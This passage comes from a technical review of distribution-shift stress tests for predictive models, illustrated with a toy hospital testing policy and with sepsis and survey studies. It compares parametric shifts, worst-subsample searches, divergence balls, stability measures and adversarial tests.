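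If every patient had the same 20% chance of a test, the answer would be δ = −0.35. When patients' chances differ, the same δ usually has a different effect on the overall rate. In the toy hospital, lowering the overall rate from 50% to 40% takes a shift of −0.51, compared with −0.41 if every patient's chance were 50%. Fixed rules also limit the rates a shift can reach. If a protocol requires the test for 10% of patients and forbids it for 5%, no uniform shift can move the overall rate below 10% or above 95%.

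Once sick and healthy patients have separate parameters, the overall testing rate is no longer enough for experts to judge a shift. They also need to see the rate in each group. Suppose the toy hospital tests 30% of its patients overall. The toy rule's error is 20% if the hospital tests 60% of the sick and none of the healthy, 50% if it tests 30% of each group, and 80% if it tests none of the sick and 60% of the healthy.

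### Three rounds of refinement

Thams and colleagues suggest that a tester could work with domain experts to define a plausible set of shifts. The tester searches for the worst shift, shows the experts the resulting testing rates and estimated loss, and tightens the limits if the experts find the shift unrealistic. The paper illustrates this with an imagined dialogue about its simulated laboratory model, which uses both the test order and the test result and is 75% accurate. In the shift function, δ₀ applies to everyone and δ₁ is an additional shift for the sick.

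| Round | Limits | Worst testing policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | All healthy patients, no sick patients | 16% |
| 2 | δ₁ between −1 and 1 | Nobody | 50% |
| 3 | δ₁ = 0, δ₀ between −1.05 and 1.05 | 11% of healthy patients, 49% of sick patients | 69% |

In the second round, the limit on δ₁ prevents large changes in how much more often clinicians test the sick than the healthy, but the search can still lower testing until nobody gets a test. The model then classifies every patient as healthy, which is correct for half of them. Any limit on δ₁ from 0 to 2 would give the same 50% accuracy, because this model is at least 50% accurate whenever clinicians test sick patients at least as often as healthy ones.

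The third round limits the overall fall in testing to "at most 20%". The paper's limit of −1.05 shows that this means 20 percentage points, from 50% of patients to 30%. If an expert had meant a relative fall of 20%, from 50% to 40%, the limit would have been −0.51 and the worst accuracy about 73%. A tester should therefore give experts the starting and final rates instead of a percentage change.

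The third round also removes δ₁, which matters just as much. If the tester kept δ₁ between −1 and 1 and let the overall testing rate move by up to 20 points, the worst accuracy would be about 62%, with clinicians testing 20% of healthy patients and 40% of sick ones. The 69% figure assumes that a new hospital would change everyone's odds of a test by the same factor. A shortage of tests might have that effect, but less experienced clinicians might change the odds more for some patients than for others.

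Thams and colleagues describe 69% accuracy as comparable to 75%, but the drop means about a quarter more mistakes. Showing experts the loss alongside the shift is also risky, because someone who wants the model to pass can keep calling shifts unrealistic until the accuracy looks acceptable. One safeguard would be to have the experts judge the testing rates before they see the loss, and to record their reason for each rejection.

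### Changes that occur together

Separate limits on each parameter allow every parameter to reach its extreme at once. A limit on the length of δ prevents this, but lets one parameter use up the whole allowance. Neither describes a hospital where testing rates for different patients tend to rise and fall together. A general quadratic limit can do so:

$$\delta^\top A\,\delta \le 1$$

The matrix A determines how much of the allowance each combination of changes uses up. For example, suppose experience suggests that the common shift in testing could be as large as 1, but the extra shift for the sick rarely exceeds 0.3. The tester can use the limit

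$$\delta_0^2 + \left(\frac{\delta_1}{0.3}\right)^2 \le 1$$

The toy rule's worst error is then about 32%, which occurs when clinicians test 13% of healthy patients and 50% of sick ones. When the testing rates for sick and healthy patients could shift independently, with a total shift length of up to 1, the worst error was 43%.

Thams and colleagues note that the limit can also have a linear term, which moves the centre of the allowed set away from the original distribution. This would suit someone who expects testing to fall and wants to allow larger decreases than increases. The set should still contain δ = 0, and the efficient search still works.

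Sometimes a single cause moves many variables. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) gives the example of a difference in sensor calibration that shifts all the features in the same direction. In its simulations, a few features had large shifts and the rest had small background shifts. The proposed method still identified the large shifts well, and the paper suggests that the model's intercept may have absorbed the background shift. A stress tester can likewise use one parameter for the common cause. If the shift adds the same δ to every affected mechanism's natural parameter, the slope of the loss with respect to δ is the sum of the separate slopes, and the curvature is the sum of all the Hessian entries for those parameters.

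### The same policy can have different sizes

A more basic objection to limiting the length of δ is that the length depends on how the tester codes the testing policy as numbers, as well as on the policy itself. This is why the same limit of 1 gave the toy rule a worst error of about 43% when the policy was coded as separate shifts, but 39% when it was coded as a common shift plus an extra one for the sick.

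Two policies show why:

| Policy | Length with separate shifts | Length with common and extra shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds up 0.71 for the healthy, down 0.71 for the sick | 1 | 1.58 |
| Log-odds down 1 for everyone | 1.41 | 1 |

Each coding allows a policy that the other excludes. Coding a separate shift for each group lets the two groups move in opposite directions with a relatively small shift, while the other coding favours moving them together.

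Adding parameters can also change the worst error that the search finds. Suppose the tester divides the sick and the healthy into equal younger and older halves, giving four parameters instead of two. The search can now vary the policy in more ways, yet the worst error under a limit of 1 falls from 43% to 38%. This happens because raising the log-odds for all healthy patients now means changing two parameters, which gives the same policy a greater length. To prevent this, the tester can weight each squared parameter by its group's share of the patients. Splitting a group then leaves a policy's length unchanged if both halves shift by the same amount.

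If the tester sets a limit such as ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 without further justification, they can change the answer by changing the coding. But once they have decided which policies to allow, every coding that can express those policies gives the same worst case. The tester therefore has to defend the set of policies, for example by comparing it with changes that have really happened. A limit on statistical distance does not depend on the coding, but Avery and colleagues argue that such limits allow large sets of shifts and lead to overly conservative decisions.

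### Calibrating the limit to real changes

A tester with records from several hospitals, or from one hospital over several years, can estimate the same mechanism in each place or year. The differences in log-odds are observed values of δ. If Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each parameter varies and which ones vary together, a natural limit is

$$\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta \le c$$

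This answers the objection about coding. If another tester codes the shifts as δ′ = Mδ, with M an invertible matrix, the covariance matrix becomes MΣM^⊤, and the new matrices cancel:

$$\delta'^\top (M\Sigma M^\top)^{-1}\delta' = \delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

Both testers therefore allow the same policies. Anchor regression, an earlier linear method by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, similarly limits shifts in a variable's mean according to how much that variable varies in the training data.

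The tester still has to choose c. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) chooses the size of a set around a forecast by dividing past forecast errors by their expected scale and taking a value near a high quantile of these scaled errors. The tester could similarly choose c so that, say, 90% of past changes between hospitals fall inside the limit.

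Another option is to check whether the worst-case guarantee holds. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) chooses the size of its ambiguity set by how often the guarantee holds on fixed batches of data. A stress tester could compute the worst-case loss from one hospital's records at several values of c, then see which values give a loss at least as high as the model's actual loss at the other hospitals. This requires outcomes from those hospitals. The guarantee could also hold for the wrong reason, if a large allowance for changes in testing happened to cover a loss caused by something else.

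Sampling noise can make past shifts look larger than they were. Suppose two hospitals have the same policy and test 27% of their healthy patients. With 100 healthy patients from each, the estimated log-odds of testing will typically differ by about 0.32. If the tester compares 31 such groups, as many as there were parameters in the face study, the estimated shift will have a length of about 1.8 even though nothing has changed, which is close to the limit of 2 used in the main face experiment. The tester therefore has to subtract the variation expected from sampling before using the differences to set a limit.

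*Calibrated inference* (2022) treats the change in distribution as random and compares its size with that of the sampling noise. If the noise is much larger, an analyst can largely ignore the shift. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) uses the same idea to form confidence intervals that are valid on average over both the random shift and the sampling noise.

*Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) uses a recent version of this random model, which divides the possible records into many equally likely regions and randomly makes some more common and others less so. This may describe many small, unrelated differences between hospitals reasonably well, but it is less suitable for a new testing policy, which systematically makes tested patients more or less common.

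There is also evidence that observed shifts help predict unobserved ones. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) analysed 680 studies at 65 sites and compared shifts in participants' observed characteristics with shifts in the rest of the distribution, conditional on those characteristics. The conditional shift was usually no stronger than the shift in observed characteristics, but only when both were measured on a standardized scale. A tester who knows how a second hospital's patients differ might use this result to guess how much its other mechanisms differ. However, the evidence comes from estimating effects across sites, so it is only a rough guide to the mechanisms behind a predictive model's errors.

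If no other sites are available, the tester can combine older records with expert judgement. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) does this when training a classifier. It uses estimated ranges, and the probability that a feature stays within them, to set an overall limit on the shift and a weight for each feature. If nobody knows which way a numerical feature will move, the method treats increases and decreases as equally likely. The paper reports good performance under shift even when the estimates were imprecise.

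Past changes can't fully determine which shifts are plausible. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) studies cases where the training environments are compatible with several robustness sets, so the data don't determine the true worst-case loss. This is likely in a stress test with many parameters. Comparing the original hospital with five others gives five observed shifts, which cover at most five directions. With 31 parameters, at least 26 independent directions would show no change, and a limit based only on the data would rule out any shift in them. The tester has to allow for some shift in those directions and can only choose the amount by judgement.

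### Reporting the loss at every size

Another reply to doubts about the limit is to avoid choosing a single one. The tester can report the worst-case loss over a range of limits and let readers decide how far along the range to look. For the toy rule, the worst errors are:

| Allowed shifts | Limit 0.5 | Limit 1 | Limit 1.5 | Limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift only | 28% | 31% | 35% | 39% |
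| Common shift plus extra shift for the sick | 32% | 39% | 45% | 50% |
| Separate shifts for healthy and sick | 34% | 43% | 52% | 60% |

The table shows that the rule is much more sensitive to how clinicians choose whom to test than to how many tests they order. But the limit at which the rule reaches a given error still depends on how the shifts are coded. If the highest acceptable error is 40%, the rule reaches it at a limit of 0.84 with separate shifts and about 1.1 with common and extra shifts. Clinicians test 40% of the healthy and 60% of the sick at one of these points, and 21% and 41% at the other. An expert can judge these testing rates, whereas the limits mean little on their own.

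*Welfare at Risk* (2025) takes this approach when evaluating treatment policies, and reports its worst-case bound across a grid of shift sizes. It also shows why zero is a poor default size. In one numerical example, the bound that ignored a shift in the population was −0.091, while the true value of the welfare measure was −0.206. Collecting more data from the original population didn't help, because the error came from the shift. The paper recommends a size close to the anticipated shift, plus a margin for estimation error that depends on the sample size.

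A range of shift sizes can be harder to interpret when there is more than one limit. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses one parameter for local changes and another for global ones. It tests a method that gives a set of possible answers for each photograph, using animal photographs from camera traps in varying positions and conditions. Many combinations of the two parameters produced sets that contained the right answer 90% of the time, and the smallest such sets had about 7 of the 182 possible classes. Identifying these combinations required labelled photographs from the shifted distribution. A tester who has none can instead mark past changes on the range, such as the largest difference in testing rates between two hospitals or the fall in testing during a shortage, and report the worst-case loss at each.

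## Bounding the shift by subpopulation size or statistical distance

A tester who doesn't know what form a change in clinicians' habits would take can omit the shift function and limit only how far the new distribution may move from the old one. Subbaswamy and colleagues do this by choosing a subsample size and searching the existing data for the subsample of that size on which the model performs worst. The size of this *worst subsample* replaces the limit on δ.

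### Finding the worst subsample

The tester divides the variables into three sets. The *immutable* variables Z keep their distribution, the *mutable* variables W may change how they depend on Z, and the *dependent* variables V respond to W and Z as before. In the factorization

$$P(Z, W, V) = P(Z)\,P(W \mid Z)\,P(V \mid W, Z)$$

only P(W | Z) changes. For a new testing policy, W is the test order, Z contains the patient's disease status and whatever else doctors consider when ordering, and V is everything else, including the result. Z can also include variables that doctors ignore, as long as they come before the order in the causal graph.

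The tester then chooses the proportion of records to keep, 1 − α. A function h(W, Z), with values between 0 and 1, gives the chance of keeping each record, and the worst-case loss is

$$R_\alpha = \sup_h \; \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)\big] \quad \text{with} \quad \mathbb{E}[h(W,Z) \mid Z] = 1-\alpha$$

where μ(W, Z) is the model's average loss on records with those values of W and Z. The condition on the right makes the search keep the same share of every kind of patient, so a 60% subsample contains 60% of the sick and 60% of the healthy at each age. Since h ignores V, the search also can't pick out the tested patients whose results happened to mislead the model. Doing so would make the laboratory less accurate, which a new ordering policy can't do.

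In the toy hospital, 134 of the 500 healthy patients have a test order, and the rule gets exactly those patients wrong. A 60% subsample keeps 300 healthy patients, and the worst one includes all 134, which is 45% of them. It also includes all 134 of the sick patients without an order. The same reasoning gives a worst error of 0.269/(1 − α), up to a maximum of 1:

| Size of subsample (1 − α) | Healthy tested | Sick tested | Worst error of the rule |
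|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26.9% | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 80% | 34% | 66% | 34% |
| 60% | 45% | 55% | 45% |
| 40% | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| 26.9% or less | 100% | 0% | 100% |

### Estimating the loss on it

The search covers every possible function h, but its solution is simple. For each kind of patient, it ranks the values of W by expected loss and keeps the worst. The cutoff η(Z) is a *conditional quantile*, the expected loss that a share α of the patients with that Z do not exceed. This allows the tester to write the worst-case loss as

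$$R_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\Big[\eta(Z) + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\max\{\mu(W,Z) - \eta(Z),\,0\}\Big]$$

For example, suppose patients of one kind fall into five equal groups with expected losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The worst 40% have an average loss of 0.45. The formula gives the same answer with a cutoff of 0.3. Two of the five groups exceed the cutoff, by 0.1 and 0.2, so the average excess over all patients is 0.06. Dividing by 0.4 gives 0.15, and adding the cutoff gives 0.45. A cutoff of 0.2 would give 0.50. A correct cutoff always minimizes the formula, so the tester can find one with *quantile regression*, a standard statistical method. Optimization researchers call this restatement the *dual* of the original search.

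The tester still has to estimate both μ and η. Flexible machine-learning methods can do this when there are many variables, but their estimates improve slowly as the data grow, and putting them straight into the formula can bias the result. The *debiased* estimator of Subbaswamy and colleagues adds a correction:

$$\hat R_\alpha = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\hat\eta_i + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\max\{\hat\mu_i - \hat\eta_i,\,0\} + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\hat h_i\,(\ell_i - \hat\mu_i)\Big]$$

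Here ĥ_i is 1 if the estimated loss of record i is above the cutoff and 0 otherwise. The last term compares the actual losses of the selected records with their predicted losses. The method applies the two regressions only to records they weren't fitted on, so a record's own loss doesn't influence whether the search selects it.

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, even if the errors of the two regressions shrink only slightly faster than N^(−1/3). The estimate is also approximately normally distributed in large samples, so the tester can compute a confidence interval.

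These guarantees depend on both regressions converging to the true functions. If the regression for μ misses a group where the model does badly, the search keeps the wrong patients and the estimate tends to be too low. This is most likely with small subsamples, because flexible methods often smooth over small groups with unusually high losses. The estimate's variance also grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − α)², so a 10% subsample needs far more data than a 50% one.

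When W is a yes/no variable, many patients have the same expected loss, and the cutoff may fall among tied patients. The method breaks ties by adding a tiny random number to each expected loss, which changes the worst-case loss by at most the largest number it can add.

### The sepsis study

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on models that diagnose sepsis. Their data covered 278,947 emergency department encounters at one hospital (Hospital A), 2.1% of which involved sepsis. They set aside 10,000 encounters for evaluation and trained the models on the rest, using 17 features from vital signs, laboratory tests and demographics. They treated disease status, age and sex as immutable and the decision to order a test as mutable.

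The researchers also had 96,574 encounters from Hospital B, in the same network. Its patients were of similar ages and 2.8% had sepsis, but clinicians there ordered the lactate test for 23% of patients, compared with 11% at Hospital A. When 1 − α was 0.39, the worst subsample of Hospital A's records also had an ordering rate of 23%, so the researchers used the model's estimated accuracy on that subsample to predict the lowest accuracy to expect at Hospital B. The model was less accurate at Hospital B than at Hospital A, and its accuracy there was roughly equal to the prediction.

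The close match is encouraging because the estimate used only outcomes from Hospital A. But it is a single comparison, and the researchers needed Hospital B's ordering rate to choose the subsample. The match is also a little surprising, because a real hospital has no reason to adopt the worst policy within the limit. Other differences between the hospitals, such as the higher rate of sepsis at Hospital B, may have contributed.

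Two hospitals with the same overall ordering rate can also test very different patients. A 39% subsample can raise the ordering rate for any kind of patient to at most 2.6 times its original value. If Hospital B tested some kind of patient four times as often as Hospital A did, its policy would fall outside this limit, and the model's loss there could exceed the worst-case loss.

The subsample may also not isolate a testing policy. In the study's causal graph, lactate orders depend only on sepsis, age and sex, but clinicians may also order lactate because a patient's heart is racing. In that case, a subsample with more orders also contains more patients with fast heart rates, just as leaving age out of the earlier example made the population older.

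The researchers compared the ordinary ("classical") random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, with a "robust" one. To train the robust model, they weighted each patient by the inverse of the probability of that patient's ordering decision, given disease status and demographics. In the weighted data, sick and healthy patients were about equally likely to have a test order, so the order itself was a weak predictor of disease.

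The robust model did better as the subsamples got smaller, but the difference was statistically significant only for subsamples of 10% or less. A shift to a subsample that small could represent a hospital going from testing 11% of some kind of patient to testing all of them. The result supports the robust model mainly for hospitals that expect a drastic change in testing.

Sepsis and test orders were less strongly correlated in the smaller of the classical model's worst subsamples. The researchers concluded that this model would do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, although doubling the ordering rate reduced accuracy only slightly. The classical model also outperformed qSOFA, a simple bedside score, on every worst subsample, even though the search had chosen those subsamples to be bad for the classical model.

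Measuring performance by accuracy weakens all these findings. With sepsis in 2.1% of encounters, a rule that never predicts it is 97.9% accurate. Since disease status is immutable, that rule would have the same accuracy on every subsample and look perfectly robust while missing every case. A tester worried about missed cases would need a loss that gives them more weight. The estimates would then be much less precise, because the evaluation data had only about 210 encounters with sepsis and a 10% subsample keeps about 21 of them.

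### Can the size of a subsample make a shift plausible?

Testing a model on the worst 20% of the data may sound like a reasonable precaution. Thams and colleagues object that even moderate subsample sizes can allow implausible policies. In the testing example, any value of 1 − α below about 0.27 allows clinicians to test every healthy patient and none of the sick, just as an unconstrained δ does. (One passage in their appendix gives the condition as α < 0.27, but the limit applies to 1 − α.)

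The problem starts with much larger subsamples. The policy of fewer tests for everyone, which gives the toy rule an error of 31%, raises the share of sick patients without a test from 26.9% to 50%. A subsample can increase a share by a factor of at most 1/(1 − α), so the tester must allow subsamples as small as 54% to include this policy. But subsamples of that size also include a policy of testing half of each group, which raises the error to 50%. The tester therefore can't choose a subsample size that allows a general fall in testing but excludes policies under which testing no longer distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones.

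A uniform shift in log-odds does this, and experts can tighten a parametric set further when they see an unrealistic result. Thams and colleagues can also let the patients' ages and the testing policy change at once, each with its own limit. The subsample method has one limit for all the mutable variables together and also lets the relations among them change.

Subsamples also have advantages, and Thams and colleagues describe the approaches as complementary. A tester who assumes that every patient's log-odds of being tested change by the same amount will miss a policy that harms the model only at certain ages. A subsample search can find such a policy without the tester specifying its form, as long as there are enough data to estimate the model's loss at each age. The tester also doesn't have to assume that a continuous mutable variable follows a Gaussian or any other particular distribution.

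The result also doesn't depend on how the tester parameterizes the shift. In the parametric search, dividing patients by age changed the toy rule's worst error. Here, adding age to the immutable variables leaves the worst subsample unchanged, because clinicians in the toy hospital test younger and older patients at the same rates.

A tester could combine the methods by first searching for the worst subsamples and checking how testing rates change in them. If these subsamples consistently have more testing of healthy older patients, for example, the tester can write a shift function with a parameter for that group and ask clinicians how much the group's testing rate could change.

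### Divergence balls

A *divergence* is a number that measures how far a distribution Q is from a distribution P, and is zero when they are the same. A *divergence ball* contains every Q whose divergence from P is at most some radius ρ. The most common choice is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average logarithm of the density ratio:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log\frac{Q}{P}\right]$$

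Setting a minimum subsample size is equivalent to bounding another divergence, the logarithm of the largest density ratio. Keeping a record with probability h multiplies its weight by h/(1 − α), which can't exceed 1/(1 − α). The radius is therefore log(1/(1 − α)), or 0.51 for a 60% subsample. The ratio can fall to zero, so even a fairly large subsample can leave out some kinds of record completely.

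Different divergences can disagree about which of two changes is larger. The table compares an outbreak that makes a rare infection ten times as common with a modest rise in something that is already common:

| Change in probability | Change in log-odds | Largest subsample that allows it | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 2.3 | 10% | 0.0014 |
| 60% to 70% | 0.44 | 86% | 0.022 |

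The outbreak is the larger change on the log-odds scale and requires a much smaller subsample, but its KL divergence is 15 times smaller because KL divergence averages over all patients and the outbreak affects very few. A KL ball that allows the common event to rise to 70% therefore also allows a far larger outbreak than this one. That would be useful if outbreaks are a real concern, but the radius alone doesn't show that such large outbreaks are allowed.

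The tester also has to decide which distribution the ball limits. The broadest choice is the *joint* distribution of inputs and outcome, which lets the search favour any records the model gets wrong, whatever they have in common. Thams and colleagues point out that for a classifier with 80% accuracy, the worst 20% subsample has an error of 100%. The worst-case error is also 100% in a KL ball with radius −log 0.2, or about 1.6. When the loss is simply right or wrong, the worst case depends only on the original error rate, so two classifiers with the same accuracy have the same worst case even if one relies on test orders and the other doesn't.

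Letting only the *marginal* distribution of the inputs change can make a model look much too safe. In the toy hospital, 26.9% of tested patients are healthy and 26.9% of untested patients are sick. If the number of tests changes but these two percentages don't, the rule's error stays at 26.9% whatever the radius. A real testing policy would change the percentages too. The evaluation method of Li, Namkoong and Xia is therefore better suited to changes in a hospital's patient mix than to changes in its testing policy. According to Thams and colleagues, the method has finite-sample guarantees that don't weaken as the number of inputs grows.

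A ball around the conditional distribution P(O | Y) lets the testing rates change but keeps the proportion of sick patients fixed. The toy rule errs equally often on sick and healthy patients, so its worst subsamples are the same under this limit as under a limit on the joint distribution. In general, the two limits give different results. If half the patients are sick, and a rule is wrong for 40% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, the worst quarter of all the records has an error rate of 100%, and 80% of the patients in it are sick. If the search must keep a quarter of the sick and a quarter of the healthy, the worst error rate is 70%.

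### The smallest shift that changes a conclusion

As with δ, a tester can look for the smallest damaging shift instead of choosing a radius. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, do this for statistical findings, such as a positive association between two variables. They look for the distribution closest to the original one at which a parameter θ, such as the slope of a regression line, becomes zero:

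$$s = \sup_Q \; \exp\{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)\} \quad \text{with} \quad \theta(Q) = 0$$

The *s-value* lies between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means a very small shift could reverse the finding. An s-value for a particular variable allows only that variable's distribution to change and holds fixed the distribution of everything else given that variable. Comparing these values across variables can show which changes would threaten the result.

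Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with almost the same regression line, illustrates the measure. All four have a slope of 0.5 and a p-value of 0.002, but their s-values are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. The points in the second dataset lie on a curve that rises and then falls, so a study with more data from the falling part could find no slope. When only the distribution of x may change, the second dataset's s-value is still 0.63, while the s-value of the first dataset, where the points scatter around a straight line, drops to 0.

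The fourth dataset shows that a finding with an s-value of 0 can still be fragile. Ten of the eleven points have the same x value, so the slope depends entirely on the remaining one. That point has a higher y value than all the others, so no reweighting that keeps it can bring the slope to zero. But without it there would be no slope to estimate, and an error in that single measurement could change the result completely.

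Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, apply the same idea to a model's loss. They define *stability* as the smallest KL divergence that brings the average loss R up to a chosen threshold y:

$$I_y = \inf_Q \big\{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) : \mathbb{E}_Q[R] \ge y\big\} = \sup_{\lambda}\big\{\lambda y - \log \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda R}]\big\}$$

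The second expression requires searching over only one number, λ, even though the first covers every distribution. The closest distribution that reaches the threshold multiplies each record's weight by a factor proportional to e^(λR), so records with high losses become more common.

The toy rule is wrong half the time at λ = 1, where the stability is 0.12. Records with errors gain weight by a factor of e relative to the others. This raises the log-odds of testing by 1 for healthy patients and lowers them by 1 for sick patients, so clinicians test half of each group. A shift function produced the same policy earlier by removing the arrow from disease to test order. The methods agree here because a record's loss depends only on disease status and the test order, and because the rule errs equally often in both groups.

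Stability can be harder to estimate at higher thresholds, because the estimate depends more on rare records with high losses. For losses with long tails, such as a gamma distribution, Namkoong and colleagues show that the best possible estimate converges more slowly once the threshold exceeds twice the average loss. At four times the average, halving the estimation error takes about 16 times as much data instead of the usual 4. This particular slowdown doesn't occur when performance is measured by error rate, which can't exceed 1.

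### Does stability predict later performance?

Namkoong and colleagues tested their measure on a survey of low-income Americans. They trained three models on 396 features from the 2015 data to predict whether a person had visited a doctor's office in the previous two weeks. They then calculated how much the distribution of ten core variables, including health status, employment and home visits by health workers, would have to change for the error to reach 44%, about three times its original level.

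| Model | Test error in 2015 | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees (LightGBM) | 14.9% | 0.64 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 |

LightGBM had the lowest error but also the lowest stability, and its performance fell substantially on data from later years, up to 2018, while the other two models continued to perform well. The researchers traced the problem to LightGBM's overreliance on the number of home visits, whose distribution had changed considerably. The stability measure had identified the weakest model without using the later data, whereas the ordinary test errors did not reveal the problem.

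However, the gaps between the models' scores did not match the gaps in their later performance. Logistic regression scored far higher than the random forest, but the two performed similarly in later years. Later performance differed more between the random forest and LightGBM, whose scores were much closer. Namkoong and colleagues suggest that their measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons, even though they had limited the shift to a few variables. With three models and one survey, the measure may also have identified the weakest model partly by luck.

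### Is a threshold easier to choose than a radius?

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) considers these measures more intuitive and interpretable than methods that require the size of the shift in advance. Namkoong and colleagues agree, since people have little sense of what a statistical distance means. This helps when comparing models, since the tester only needs to know which one withstands a larger shift.

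To decide whether a single model is safe, however, the tester still has to judge whether the shift is large enough to be unlikely. The smallest shift that raises the toy rule's error to 40% has a KL divergence of 0.040 and a length of 0.84 in log-odds, and requires a 67% subsample. All three numbers describe the same policy, which experts would again have to judge by its testing rates, 40% for the healthy and 60% for the sick.

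Based on their experience, Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, although they say the right cutoff depends on the expected shift. LightGBM's stability converts to 0.53 on the same scale, so this rule would not have flagged the model, which later failed. The rule was meant for statistical parameters, not prediction errors, but the example shows why a tester can't rely on one cutoff for every problem.

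The argument is strongest when the required shift is clearly unrealistic. Namkoong and colleagues compare it to the debate about smoking and lung cancer, in which researchers calculated how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to explain the association. The required strength was so extreme that smoking became a much more credible explanation. A stress test would be similarly convincing if a model failed only when clinicians tested more healthy patients than sick ones.

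### Changing the records as well as their weights

All the measures so far reweight existing records, so they can't represent a faulty instrument that changes the recorded values. In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) also allow the recorded values to change. They look for the smallest combined change to the values and weights that raises the loss to a chosen threshold.

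The tester sets the strength of two penalties. θ₁ scales the penalty for changing a record's inputs, which is proportional to the squared distance they move, and θ₂ scales the penalty for changing the record's weight. The outcome can't change. If θ₁ is infinite, only the weights can change, and the method reduces to measures like those of Namkoong and colleagues. If θ₂ is infinite, only the inputs can change.

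For a classifier whose loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the solution depends on how far each record is from being misclassified. Let d be the smallest squared distance that would make the classifier get the record wrong, with d = 0 if it is already wrong. When the cost of reweighting corresponds to KL divergence, the new weight is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\max\{a - \theta_1 d,\; 0\}}{\theta_2}\right)$$

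where a is a number that the search adjusts until the loss reaches the threshold. If a, θ₁ and θ₂ are all 1, a record that is already misclassified gets a relative weight of 2.7. A record with d = 0.25 gets a weight of 2.1, and the search also moves its inputs just far enough to cause an error. A record with d = 2 stays as it is, with a weight of 1.

This could reasonably describe measurement error, where a laboratory value near a decision boundary might easily fall on the other side. It is less suitable for a change in testing policy, because the search can alter a patient's test order without producing a matching result, or change a laboratory value without changing the disease that caused it. The two penalties also have no obvious values, and Blanchet and colleagues treat them as settings that the tester adjusts to explore different mixtures of corrupted records and changing populations.

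## Comparison with random, corruption and adversarial tests

Researchers who study image classifiers also look for small changes that make a model fail, but they usually change the inputs instead of the distribution. An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has altered slightly, in a way chosen to make a particular model err. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, define the adversarial perturbation of an input x as the shortest change that alters the model's prediction:

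$$r^*(x) = \arg\min_r \|r\| \quad \text{with} \quad f(x+r) \neq f(x)$$

For a photograph, r is a list of changes to the pixel values, and these can be too small for a person to notice.

A *corruption benchmark* applies everyday damage, such as blur, to every test image, regardless of which model is being tested. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known one, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

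In the notation used so far, the losses that the tests measure are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{corruption:} \quad & \mathbb{E}_c\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(c(X)),Y)\big] \\
\text{adversarial:} \quad & \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|r\|\le b}\ell(f(X+r),Y)\Big] \\
\text{mechanism shift:} \quad & \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

where c is a corruption from the list and b is the longest perturbation the tester allows. The adversarial test takes the maximum inside the average, so it can choose a different change for each record after seeing the right answer. The mechanism-shift search takes it outside, so a single δ has to apply to the whole population.

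The toy hospital shows how much this matters:

| Test | Change | Error of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 26.9% |
| Random mechanism shift | δ of length 1 in a random direction | 29% on average |
| Corruption | The test order is wrong in a random 10% of records | 31.5% |
| Worst mechanism shift | δ of length 1 in the worst direction | 42.7% |
| Adversarial | The test order is changed wherever this causes an error | 100% |

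The adversarial test reaches 100% because the rule uses only one input, and changing that input always changes the answer. A hospital would produce the same result only if it tested all its healthy patients and none of its sick ones.

The tests also differ in what limits the change and in what a failure means. The table includes two kinds of test that use generated images, which come up later in this section.

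| Test | What changes | What limits the change | Does the model guide the search? | Do the labels stay valid? | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mechanism shifts | The distribution | The length of δ | No | Yes | Even an unremarkable change in the process does harm |
| Corruption benchmark | Every input | A list of corruptions and severities | No | Usually, unless the damage hides the object | The model copes badly with that kind of damage |
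| Adversarial test | Each input separately | The length of r | Yes | Usually, if r is small | Someone able to alter the inputs can cause errors |
| Chosen counterfactual images | One or two attributes of every image | The tester's choice and the generator's range | No | Only if the generator preserves what the label describes | The model probably does worse when that attribute changes |
| Search over generated images | Visible attributes or the generator's internal code | The generator's range | Usually | Often uncertain | The model fails on certain images, which may be rare |
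| Mechanism-shift search | The distribution | The allowed values of δ | Yes, through its losses | Yes | A particular change in the process would do harm |

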